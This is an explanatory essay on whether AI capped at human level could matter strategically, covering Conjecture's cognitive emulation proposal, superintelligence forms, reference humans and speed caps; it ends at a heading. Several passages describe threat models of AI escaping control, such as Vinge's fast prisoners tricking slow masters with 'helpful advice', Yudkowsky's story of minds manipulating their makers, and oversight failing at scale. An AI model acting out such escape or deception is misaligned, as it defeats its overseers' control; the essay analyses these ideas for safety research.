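# Can human-bounded AI be useful enough to matter strategically?

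## What is human-bounded AI, and what is disputed about its usefulness?

Human-bounded AI is artificial intelligence that its designers deliberately limit to what a specified human could think and do. That person, real or composite, is called the reference human, and an AI limited this way is called a capped system. An uncapped system is one whose developer sets no upper limit on its abilities. Most of the leading AI companies are trying to build uncapped systems.

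A cap is meant to make AI safer. Laws, audits and security rules rely on people's long experience of what other people can plan, discover and hide, and nobody has such experience with a mind that outthinks every human. One objection is that a capped system would be pointless, since the world already contains billions of human-level minds. Supporters reply that software can run fast, around the clock and in thousands of copies, so a system no cleverer than a person might still do things that no person or company can. But running that many copies nonstop may not be as safe as relying on one person.

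### Conjecture's cognitive emulation proposal

In February 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed building AI systems whose abilities people can predict and bound, in a post titled *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*. Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which means making a system reliably do what its makers want even when it is far more capable than they are. Conjecture wanted to build bounded systems first. It thought this would be far simpler than aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work) and a useful step towards doing so.

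With cognitive emulation, or CoEm, Conjecture wanted to reproduce the logic of human thinking, not copy a brain neuron by neuron. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out that logic, as long as nothing unaccounted for happened underneath. A CoEm would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A conventional chess engine doesn't fit that description, however well it plays, because it wins by searching through millions of positions.

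The main obstacle is what the post calls "Magic", computation that works although nobody knows how. Modern machine learning consists largely of Magic, and developers usually get new abilities by adding more of it. Conjecture proposed using as little as possible and keeping track of where it is used. Its practical argument was that users kept finding new abilities and failures in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. A developer who doesn't yet know what a system can do cannot tell when it has become dangerous.

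Conjecture also gave a test for whether a system qualifies. Replacing the people in any procedure with CoEms should leave the procedure working much as before. Existing laws and institutions would then still work, because they depend on participants having human limits. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in a comment that people do not know how to make human institutions behave well either, and pointed to the companies racing to build AI. The objection is fair against the post's optimism about institutions, but Conjecture claimed little about human nature. In a footnote, it disclaims any belief that humans are inherently aligned, or that human thinking would hold up through 100,000 years of self-improvement. The only advantage it claimed was familiarity, in that people know roughly the conditions under which human thinking goes tolerably well.

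From the start, Conjecture hoped to use bounded systems to speed up alignment research enough for humanity to leave the "acute risk period", the time in which somebody might deploy an AGI that nobody can control, before the first AGI arrived. It admitted that this was a slower way to build powerful AI. It likened a CoEm to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that took a lot of bespoke human work, rather than to AlphaZero, DeepMind's later self-taught program, which was in some sense simpler and far stronger. It also admitted that a malicious or negligent user could still do enormous damage with a CoEm.

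### A thousand ordinary intelligences

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, explained the idea at more length that June in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. He first described a CoEm as a system as smart as humans and no smarter. Greenberg pointed out that this is hard to apply, because Deep Blue already beat everyone at chess and ChatGPT had read more than anyone ever has. Leahy agreed and said instead that a CoEm solves problems the way humans do. He said it might well still outperform people, because it would not sleep or have emotional problems, both of which he considered large bottlenecks in human work.

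Leahy then said that, under the cap, a CoEm should let its user function as a thousand intelligences of ordinary strength, rather than as one intelligence a thousand times smarter. (The published transcript has "1,001x AGIs", apparently a mishearing of "1,000 1x AGIs".) He also set a ceiling. If John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science, could not invent a technology, a CoEm should not be able to either. Leahy expected that such technologies exist and that they would be extremely dangerous. Von Neumann is a very high ceiling for something described as ordinary, and what the cap allows depends heavily on which human is used as the reference.

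A CoEm was to be kept within human bounds by a record of its reasoning. A language model such as GPT-4 can write a program and explain it, but the explanation may have no connection with how the model produced the program, and a second request may produce a different explanation. A CoEm would deliver the program with a trace of the steps that actually produced it, and the user could inspect the evidence and logic behind any step. Leahy thought this was possible because his own computer had a similar record behind it. He did not know how all of it worked, but he argued that an unbroken chain of explanations, each within human ability, ran from the physics of transistors to the operating system, because otherwise the tens of thousands of people involved could not have coordinated to build it.

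Greenberg replied that scientists often follow hunches they cannot explain and work out the step-by-step argument afterwards, when they have to convince colleagues. Leahy largely agreed. He said that reproducing human intuition cleanly was a research project of perhaps fifty years, and that large language models could stand in for it in the meantime. He thought intuition mattered less than people suppose, since most science happens on paper, between people and in institutions. Even so, using language models this way puts Magic back inside the system where the thinking is hardest to explain, and the bound then depends on everything around those points being simple enough to inspect.

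This account limits both the system's method and its results. The system reasons only in ways that people reason, and it invents nothing that von Neumann could not have invented. A system that works entirely in steps a competent chemist could follow, but takes a million of them overnight, satisfies the limit on method. Whether it satisfies the limit on results depends on whether von Neumann is allowed one working life or unlimited time, and Leahy set no time limit when he stated the test. Much of the disagreement over human-bounded AI is about how much time to allow.

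### What became of the proposal

A month after the interview, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described a more commercial version of the idea. The company would build libraries of human-level "macros", each for a specific task, with a person in the loop. It ruled out uncapped scaling, autonomous agents and swarms of agents. Conjecture said it intended the resulting systems to be less powerful than a superintelligence. If the design worked, the remaining danger would come from how people used the systems rather than from what the systems did on their own.

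In 2024, full cognitive emulation was still some way off. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) placed it last of five phases and introduced it as speculation, though they said Conjecture had already done a fair amount of work on it. The company offered users Tactics, a platform for writing programs that call language models from outside providers, with the option to switch between models. In August 2025, on its product page *Tactics*, Conjecture was still looking for partners and calling the platform the foundation of cognitive emulation.

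None of these documents describes a released system with abilities capped at human level. Tactics gave programmers a more inspectable way to work with other companies' models, whose abilities Conjecture did not control. So the proposal produced no working capped system whose usefulness anyone could measure, and arguments about usefulness have to rely on theory and on evidence from uncapped AI.

In March 2026 Leahy, who had led the Conjecture project until that year, announced that it was coming to an end. He is now US Director of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI. The group has briefed more than a hundred members of the US Congress and staff since mid-2025. In a 2026 episode of the Modern CTO podcast, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence*, Leahy discussed why an outright ban might be the safest path. This partly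 continues his earlier position, because he and Alfour had already written that their roadmap assumed a decision not to go straight for superintelligence. Their plan for capped AI had therefore come to depend on someone else restraining uncapped AI.

### Three ways to exceed a human

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary that makes the cap easier to state. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises:

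- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. An example would be a lawyer who reads a year's worth of contracts before lunch and makes the same judgements, and the same mistakes, as any good lawyer.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Imagine a law firm with ten million competent lawyers, organised well enough to examine every contract in a country at once.
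- Quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, whatever the speed. The usual comparison is with other animals: a chimpanzee with a thousand years to spare, or a thousand companions, would still not understand a contract.

Leahy's cap excludes only quality superintelligence from this list. A thousand ordinary intelligences are a step towards the collective form, and a system that never sleeps and thinks at machine speed is a step towards the speed form. Conjecture's ban on autonomous swarms restricts how copies may work together, and the person in the loop may slow them down, but the ban doesn't limit how many tasks the macros can carry out or how quickly.

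Bostrom also noted that the forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, because each is better suited to some tasks than the others, but have the same indirect reach, because any one of them could eventually build the others. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep the forms apart. Systems capped by the von Neumann test would be unable to build a quality superintelligence only if von Neumann could not have invented one. Yet the companies now trying to build one employ human researchers, who reason in human ways. If those researchers can succeed, a large enough number of capped systems could succeed too, even if none of them ever had a superhuman thought.

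### The dispute and the dilemma

One part of the dispute is whether speed, copies and constant availability are enough for human-bounded AI to matter strategically, meaning that it could change who controls advanced AI, how safely it arrives or how fast the world changes. Leahy and Alfour argued that emulated human thinking would be extremely valuable economically, since the present economy runs entirely on human thinking. This is hard to deny if the systems are cheap and reliable, but commercial value is a much lower bar than strategic value. A human-bounded system that drafts contracts for a tenth of a lawyer's fee could be a good product without affecting any of those strategic outcomes. If such a system found a way to align a superintelligence, that would have strategic value only if it came before somebody deployed a superintelligence without that method.

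Timing is therefore the weak point in Conjecture's plan, which Conjecture itself described as slower. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, three early readers asked whether CoEm could compete with systems that rely on Magic, or would work only if governments banned Magic. The roadmap's later assumption that nobody races to superintelligence nearly amounts to saying that the plan needs such help. It still leaves open how much a capped system could achieve in the time available.

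The other part of the dispute is whether a system with enough speed and enough copies to matter is still safely bounded. A commenter on the same list of questions asked whether an AI that writes at a human level, but produces long texts in seconds, day and night, is still within the range of human capabilities. Its method may be, but its effects on an office, a market or an election plainly are not, and Conjecture's test of swapping people for CoEms concerns effects. Speed and copying also weaken the appeal to familiarity. A thousand copies that think ten times as fast as a person do ten thousand years of thinking in a calendar year, and nobody has observed human thinking under such conditions. Leahy himself said in the *Clearer Thinking* interview that a thousand amoral von Neumanns could probably destroy the world.

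He also acknowledged that a user could easily undo the bound by running a CoEm in a loop that feeds its output back to it and telling it to build nanotechnology. The guarantees would then no longer hold, and he expected that breaking them would often make the system stronger. Supervising many copies poses a related problem. If a person needs one minute to check an hour of one copy's reasoning, a thousand copies generate nearly seventeen hours of checking every hour. The supervisor can slow the copies down, losing much of the multiplier, or leave most of the reasoning unread, with much less reason to trust it.

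If the makers of a human-bounded AI limit its speed, numbers and autonomy, it may stay as safe as the people it imitates and change very little. But they may lose the safety that justified the cap if they allow enough of these for the system to affect how advanced AI arrives. Human-bounded AI would avoid this dilemma if there were a range in which the multipliers are large enough to matter strategically but small enough for people to control. Whether such a range exists is an open question, as is whether it would include Leahy's figure of a thousand, for which he gave no derivation.

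## Which humans set the ceiling?

A developer who wants to build human-bounded AI has to decide which human is the bound. People differ enormously in ability, so a cap at the level of the median adult is very different from a cap at the level of the world's best specialist. Leahy's von Neumann test sets the ceiling at one exceptional person. Other writers have put human level well below that or far above it.

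The choice of humans matters a lot when the task is finding software flaws. The Linux kernel, the core program of most servers and every Android phone, has tens of millions of lines of code. Some of its flaws let an ordinary user gain administrator powers, which security researchers call local privilege escalation. An AI system that finds these flaws helps attackers as much as it helps the people who fix them.

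| Reference human | What the cap would allow | What the cap would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Following a checklist; noticing that a program crashes and reporting it | Understanding the kernel's source code, and so nearly all security work |
| Competent professional | Running standard testing tools, recognising familiar kinds of mistake, writing a repair | Finding flaws that have survived years of review by other professionals |
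| Best living expert in one field | Finding those flaws, and inventing a new kind of attack on the kernel | Equal skill in other fields, such as chip physics or cryptography |
| Composite of the best expert in every field | Combining the kernel, the hardware, the encryption and the habits of the machine's owner in one attack | Only what no expert in any field could do |
| Team or institution | Searching the whole kernel and keeping up with every change to it, as a large security agency might | Only what no organisation could do |

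The table assumes people have only their current training. After ten years of study, some median adults would belong in the second row, so even the lowest cap is vague unless we specify how long the reference human may prepare.

It also ranks tasks by difficulty and ignores volume. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that AI systems recently found nearly a thousand privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs. An excellent researcher might have found many of these flaws individually, but hardly a thousand in one career. Whether the AI systems exceeded an expert-level cap depends on whether the cap applies to each finding or to the total.

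### What a better reference human is worth

If a capped system reproduces a particular mind, a copy of an outstanding researcher needs about as much computing power as a copy of a mediocre one. The developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to copy the outstanding researcher, and in science the difference between the two is very large.

Alfred Lotka, a statistician, counted publications in chemistry and physics in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926). About 60 percent of authors had only one paper, and the number of authors with *n* papers fell roughly as 1/*n*², so for every hundred authors with one paper there was about one with ten. Later counts show more concentration. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) covered some 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011.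 Fewer than 1 percent of them published in every one of those 16 years, but they wrote or co-wrote 41.7 percent of all the papers and 87.1 percent of those with more than a thousand citations. *Global Citation Inequality Is on the Rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) found that the most-cited 1 percent of scientists increased their share of citations from 14 percent in 2000 to 21 percent in 2015. At 21 percent, the average scientist in that group receives about 26 times as many citations as the average scientist outside it.

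William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested in 1957 why the gap is so wide. Publishing a good paper takes several abilities, such as choosing a problem, working on it competently, recognising a result and writing it up. If these abilities multiply rather than add, modest advantages compound. A researcher who is 50 percent better than a colleague at each of eight abilities would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). So the best researcher need not have any single ability far outside the ordinary range.

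These figures probably overstate the gain from copying a top scientist. Citations partly reflect fame and seniority, and the head of a large laboratory puts her name on papers that thirty other people worked on, whose contributions wouldn't come with a copy of her mind. But even if talent explained only a fifth of a 26-fold gap, a developer who chose an average scientist as the reference human would give up four-fifths of the possible output.

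Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applied this reasoning in *The Age of Em* (2016) to an economy of "ems", emulations of particular human brains that run on computers. Because employers can copy a trained worker at will, competition pushes wages down towards the cost of the computer, and employers choose whichever mind does most for that cost. A small advantage is enough to win nearly all the work of a given kind, because employers can fill every job with copies of the same worker and pay for the training only once. Hanson concluded that copies of a few hundred exceptional people would dominate the em workforce.

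If he is right, a rule that no system may exceed its human original would produce a workforce of top experts rather than ordinary workers. Copies of the best kernel researcher would search for flaws, copies of the best cryptographer would attack the encryption, and copies of the best people in other fields would do the work there. Each copy would stay within an expert-level cap, but the workforce as a whole would have the skills of the composite.

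Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's whole analysis depends on who gets emulated, and that no standard academic theory answers this. He expected people to copy "the most robot-like people" and treat the copies as slaves. In that case, he wrote, at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. He praised the number of Hanson's forecasts but wished Hanson had put far more work into defending the assumption behind them.

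Caplan's objection weakens Hanson's picture of em society more than it weakens the claim that a few originals would dominate. Even if only one person in a thousand were docile enough for the buyers, there would still be about eight million people to pick a few hundred brilliant ones from. His objection does change the kind of person at the ceiling, since employers would be selecting for temperament as well as skill. A commenter on Caplan's post wanted to go further by copying the best minds, working out what made them intelligent and then removing whatever made them human. That would also remove the familiarity with human minds that the case for a cap depends on.

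### Definitions that set a floor

AI researchers have published several definitions of human-level AI that a developer might want to use as a ceiling. These definitions differ widely in which humans they compare AI to.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) grades systems by the share of people they match. "Emerging" systems are equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. "Competent" systems reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Exceptional" systems the 99th, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so an essay in English is compared only with essays by fluent writers. This doesn't settle who counts as skilled in the kernel example, where the group could be everyone who programs for a living or only the much smaller number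 who look for kernel flaws. An average member of the smaller group might well rank near the top of the larger one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a more demanding standard in a survey of forecasters. Under it, an AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The standard uses professionals' performance in 2025, so it does not rise as people get better tools.

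AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, doesn't specify a percentile of human ability. Its *Human-Level AI* (2014) defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition covers what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. AI Impacts also distinguishes a machine that matches a human at any cost from one that does so at human cost. This distinction matters for a capped system because one that costs ten billion dollars a year to run could still break into a power grid, but would be too expensive to use for answering letters.

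Small changes in the wording of these definitions can greatly change the forecasts. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 replies. The respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, and of machines being able to automate every occupation by 2098. AI Impacts did not have a clear explanation for the 56-year gap between two events that might be expected to come close together.

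All three definitions are flawed as ceilings because they set a minimum level of ability rather than a maximum. Morris and colleagues state explicitly that a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks. A system could therefore find kernel flaws that no human would find and still be rated "Competent", as long as it was middling at most other things.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), by contrast, rejects the whole comparison, arguing that "human" is not a well-defined standard because people differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. This goes too far if it means that no comparison is useful, since employers compare people for particular jobs every day. The point about tools is harder to dismiss. A security researcher with a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software random input until something crashes, finds flaws she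 would never find by reading the code, and with a modern AI model she finds still more. Genewein and colleagues note that humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it. They rule this out by fixing the date of the tools. Their superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A cap based on human ability also needs a fixed date for tools, or the ceiling will rise whenever the reference human gets a better AI assistant.

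### The composite expert

Because the Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes the word "every", it describes a composite of many professionals rather than any one person. Plenty of people reach the 90th percentile in one occupation, but nobody reaches it in all of law, accounting, software security and several hundred others.

Even a modest standard has this effect once it covers many abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. One profile it describes is a system above the human median on all ten. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would fit that profile. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do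 well on others. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the proportion rises to one in eleven. Under the same assumptions, about one person in a hundred thousand would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

Expertise is scarcer than general ability because it takes time to acquire. A brilliant person who needs ten years to reach the top of a field might master three or four fields before retiring. A composite of the best people in a hundred fields has the equivalent of a thousand years of training, which is more than even the most talented person could fit into a lifetime.

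The composite could also combine knowledge from different fields more easily than a group of specialists could. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The next year security researchers at Google used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take control of a Linux machine. Their attack combined chip physics with detailed knowledge of how the kernel lays out its memory, and they developed it because they had read the first group's work. One mind with both kinds of expertise would not have needed the publication. It could also look for similar connections across all the other pairs of fields, and a hundred fields make 4,950 pairs. Each step would still be one that some living expert could take.

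Genewein and colleagues reserve "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts, but they remark that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and never above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. A developer could therefore keep a promise never to exceed the best human at anything and still build a system that Bostrom would probably classify as superintelligent. Capping a system at one named person's abilities avoids this, but it also rules out the general-purpose assistant that most customers want, which can both draft contracts and debug programs.

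### Uneven abilities

Current AI systems do not come close to matching any one person's mix of strengths and weaknesses. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes them as highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others, often closely related ones. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. AI Impacts pointed out years earlier that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than humans at many skills, because it won't qualify until its weakest skill reaches human level.

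A developer could cap the system's average ability, but its strongest skills would then exceed any human's. Capping the strongest skill would keep the system within human bounds but remove most of its usefulness, because development would have to stop when the system equalled the best human at, say, recalling facts, even if it still could not plan a week's work. The remaining option, a separate ceiling for each skill, comes closest to what supporters of a cap want, but it requires someone to list the skills and measure every one.

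It is much harder to test whether a system stays below a ceiling than whether it reaches a floor. Morris and colleagues argue that once a system passes a broad set of tests, including new ones that the testers add, any undiscovered failures are probably too specialised to matter. That is reasonable for certifying that a system is good enough, but not for certifying that it isn't too good, because a specialised talent can still matter. An undiscovered talent for exploiting one narrow type of kernel flaw could open millions of machines to an intruder.

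### Copying human limits directly

A developer could copy the limits that hold human skills down instead of measuring the skills themselves. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed this for a system that would be at most as capable as an average person. "Artificial stupidity" here means limitations that designers deliberately introduce to match human ability at a task. Video games already do this, for example by making enemies miss their first shot.

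Many of their limits concern hardware. They put the brain's storage capacity at no more than 10¹⁵ bits but recommended far less for a machine, around ten megabytes. They considered anything above ten gigabytes unsafe, because the system could then store a copy of Wikipedia and have all human knowledge at hand. For working memory, they started from the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven items in mind, and allowed the machine two or three pointers to items in long-term storage. Like people, the machine would also take longer to decide when it had more possibilities to consider.

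Such limits slow a system down but don't cap what it can achieve. In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while running on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, against about 200 million for Deep Blue. Better methods made up for a ten-thousandfold loss of speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledged that the brain's methods may not be efficient, and that a machine with fewer operations per second than a brain might therefore still outperform it.

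They therefore added limits in software. The system would be unable to rewrite its own code and would have a selection of human biases. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things take, was supposed to stop it from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's normal use, was supposed to stop it from hacking anything. But finding a flaw in the kernel means seeing a use its programmers never intended. A system with enough functional fixedness to be safe in this respect would be useless for repairing the kernel. It would also be more limited than the people who do that work now, who have the same bias and overcome it.

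Trazzi and Yampolskiy also argued that nobody can write down the full set of human limits without first solving most of artificial intelligence. A complete specification would require predicting which questions a person could answer in a given time and what the answers would look like. A system that could do this could also impersonate a human in unlimited conversation, a task they class among the hardest in AI. They instead set maximum values for particular resources, and they concede that an AI under such heavy constraints may not be generally intelligent.

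## Does a human-level mind that runs faster stay human-level?

To cap a system at the level of a reference human, someone must also decide how much time that human gets. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that he announced in 1993. If he worked 2,000 hours a year, a system that thought exactly as he does, but 10,000 times faster, would do the same work in under an hour and a half. A human took every one of those steps, but no human has produced such a proof that quickly.

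### A thousand years of work in a day

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is an emulated brain, like one of Hanson's ems, running on fast hardware. In a passage that the blogger Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem extremely slow to such a mind. Even at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet.

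According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence 5*, a digital mind could run much faster than a human one, partly because its components would be about ten million times faster than neurons. This makes large speed-ups physically plausible, but thought might not speed up by the same factor, because nobody knows how many component operations it takes to reproduce the work of one neuron. Today's language models commonly write dozens of words a second, while a person speaks two or three.

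*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of runaway machine intelligence, describes how human-level AI systems might keep getting faster without needing to get smarter. Suppose they take over the design of computer chips, and chip speed doubles after every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would eventually stop the process.

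Chalmers, however, assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so running a mind faster, with no other change, doesn't make it more intelligent. He also points out that improving a brain emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the same brain. By his definitions, Bostrom's emulation of an ordinary person would still be at human level when running a million times faster. But Chalmers thinks fast emulations might build a system more intelligent than any human much sooner than people could. Even if gains in intelligence soon tailed off, he expects that a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one.

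*That Alien Message* (2008), a work of fiction by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates what a fast mind might do. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and people on Earth work out that the changes encode pictures of another universe. The first picture contains about four million bits, and the second arrives ten years later. Humanity infers the other universe's physics and concludes that its own world is a simulation running on a computer there. It persuades its slow-witted alien makers to give it internet access, then gets one of them to mix some vials that arrive by post, which produces the first self-assembling machines. The aliens, who stand for us, are overtaken three days after they first speak to the humans. Those three days last half a billion years for the humans, who think about 60 billion times faster.

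The story doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because its humans have other advantages. Their average IQ is 140, and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in reality. A whole civilisation works on the problem, with new generations replacing the old. Yudkowsky ends by attributing the humans' victory to being smarter as well as faster. His main point was that scientists learn only a tiny part of what they could from their data. Even so, years of work by the best minds on Earth fail to settle which of two rival theories of the first picture is right. People find out only when the second picture provides the missing observation.

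Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that an agent that speeds up while its surroundings don't can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it gets fewer observations per hour of thought, and Hutter suspected that there may be a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. The value of speed also depends on the task. A perfect strategy for noughts and crosses is easy to learn, and a player who knows it gains nothing by thinking faster. Perfect play in chess requires more calculation than any feasible computer could do, so extra speed remains useful.

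### Vinge's dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that speed cannot supply a missing ability. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". Presumably it would not, though Vinge added that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might change the result. He called a fast human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for what Bostrom later called quality superintelligence. If people are to a strongly superhuman mind as dogs are to people, there are insights that no person would reach in a thousand years.

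But Vinge did not think weak superhumanity was safe. He asks readers to imagine being confined to their house, with little access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over some years the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Five years for the prisoners would be less than three minutes for the masters. The dog example suggests that speed cannot create every ability, but people already have the abilities needed for deception and escape, so the example gives little reason to rely on a cap.

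Vinge also expected such a mind to burn out in a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 years. In the magazine version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grows would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. If so, Bostrom's millennium in a day might yield far less than a thousand years' worth of new ideas, unless the operators kept restarting the mind from a fresh copy.

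### Are people short of anything but time and memory?

Vinge's analogy works only if people lack some further ability, as dogs lack human ones. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that such an ability exists. He considers humans universal explainers, able to understand anything that any other being could.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch divided the argument into hardware and software. He said that a brain, like an ordinary computer, can run any program given enough time and memory, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory, which machines can extend. On the software side, he sees no reason to expect any concept to be inherently beyond people's grasp. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated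 that parts of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference. If they lack anything else, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and he likens believing that to believing in the supernatural.

On this view, Vinge is right that a faster dog's mind would not reach human insight, but wrong to think a similar limit applies to people. The dog lacks the program for creating explanations, and running its mind faster does not supply one. Deutsch guessed in the interview that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made the necessary changes neuron by neuron. Because people already have the program, a human mind with enough speed and memory could eventually understand whatever a superintelligence understands. A cap that excluded only superhuman quality would then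 exclude nothing, which would make capped systems more useful but also less safe.

Deutsch's critics in the same online discussion found gaps in the software half of his argument. Nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, so its innate structure might permanently rule out some ideas. The claim is also very hard to check, because people cannot list the explanations they are unable to think of. Deutsch himself presented it as a guess that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us. He may be right that there is no level above ours, but the universality of computers does not prove it, since running a program is much easier than inventing one.

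The hardware half has better support. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any algorithm by following a table of rules. That claim has held up, although Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* recounts that Turing was never fully satisfied with his argument for it, because he thought it ultimately appealed to intuition. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the same rules, so in principle they could work through every calculation in a superintelligent program by hand and write down its answer.

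A language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one fragment of a word. In practice, a person doing one of these every second, without sleep, would take more than 6,000 years to produce that fragment.

Even an enormous increase in speed may not make an impractical method practical. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and Deutsch conceded to Patel that people could not solve some cases of it in the age of the universe. With 30 cities there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about ten thousand times the age of the universe, and a machine a million times faster could handle only four more cities in the same time. Yet in 2006 mathematicians proved that they had found the shortest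 route through 85,900 points, using methods that rule out almost all routes without checking them. People invented those methods, which is a point in Deutsch's favour. But, as with Pocket Fritz, a better method helped more than speed.

A person can also calculate by hand without understanding the calculation. One of Deutsch's critics remarked that, as a small child, he could have learned to carry out the steps of formal logic without knowing why he was doing them, but could not have worked them out again if he forgot them. If "what a human could do" includes blindly following rules, a cap excludes nothing, because a person could in principle execute any program. A usable cap has to refer to what the reference human could work out and understand for herself.

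### Two readings of the cap

A developer can still read that limit in two ways. A fixed-time cap lets a system do whatever the reference human could do in a stated period, such as a working day. An unlimited-time cap lets it do whatever that human could do, however long it took.

Suppose the reference human is an experienced patent lawyer, and the system thinks 100 times as fast as she does. In an eight-hour day it does 800 hours of her work, about twenty weeks. If the cap is one day of her work, the system reaches it in less than five minutes, and the developer then has to slow it down or switch it off. Raising the cap only delays this, since even a cap of her whole forty-year career would be reached in 33 days if the system ran day and night.

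The unlimited-time cap still holds at any speed, because running the lawyer's mind faster changes when it reaches an answer but not which answers it can reach. Hutter makes a similar distinction between performance per unit of real time and performance per unit of the agent's own time. If an observer recorded the system's reasoning and replayed it at a hundredth of the speed, it would look like ordinary legal work. But replaying one day of reasoning would take more than three months, which is a serious problem for anyone supervising the system.

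The case for human-bounded AI uses both readings. Leahy's von Neumann test is an unlimited-time cap, since he set no deadline. But Conjecture's claim that existing institutions would keep working depends on a fixed-time cap, because institutions are built around how fast people work. A court that gives each side thirty days to respond assumes that neither side can prepare eight years' worth of arguments in that time. The fast patent lawyer could prepare that much using only human-level reasoning.

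An unlimited-time cap is also nearly impossible to test, because nobody can find out what a person would achieve in a thousand years. For instance, we don't know whether an average mathematician with 7,000 years would have found Wiles's proof. If so, speed can turn a mediocre reference human into a great one, and a developer gains little safety by choosing the mediocre one. If not, extra time can't make up for differences in ability between people, just as Vinge argued it can't between dogs and humans, and the choice of reference human matters a great deal.

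### Waiting for the world

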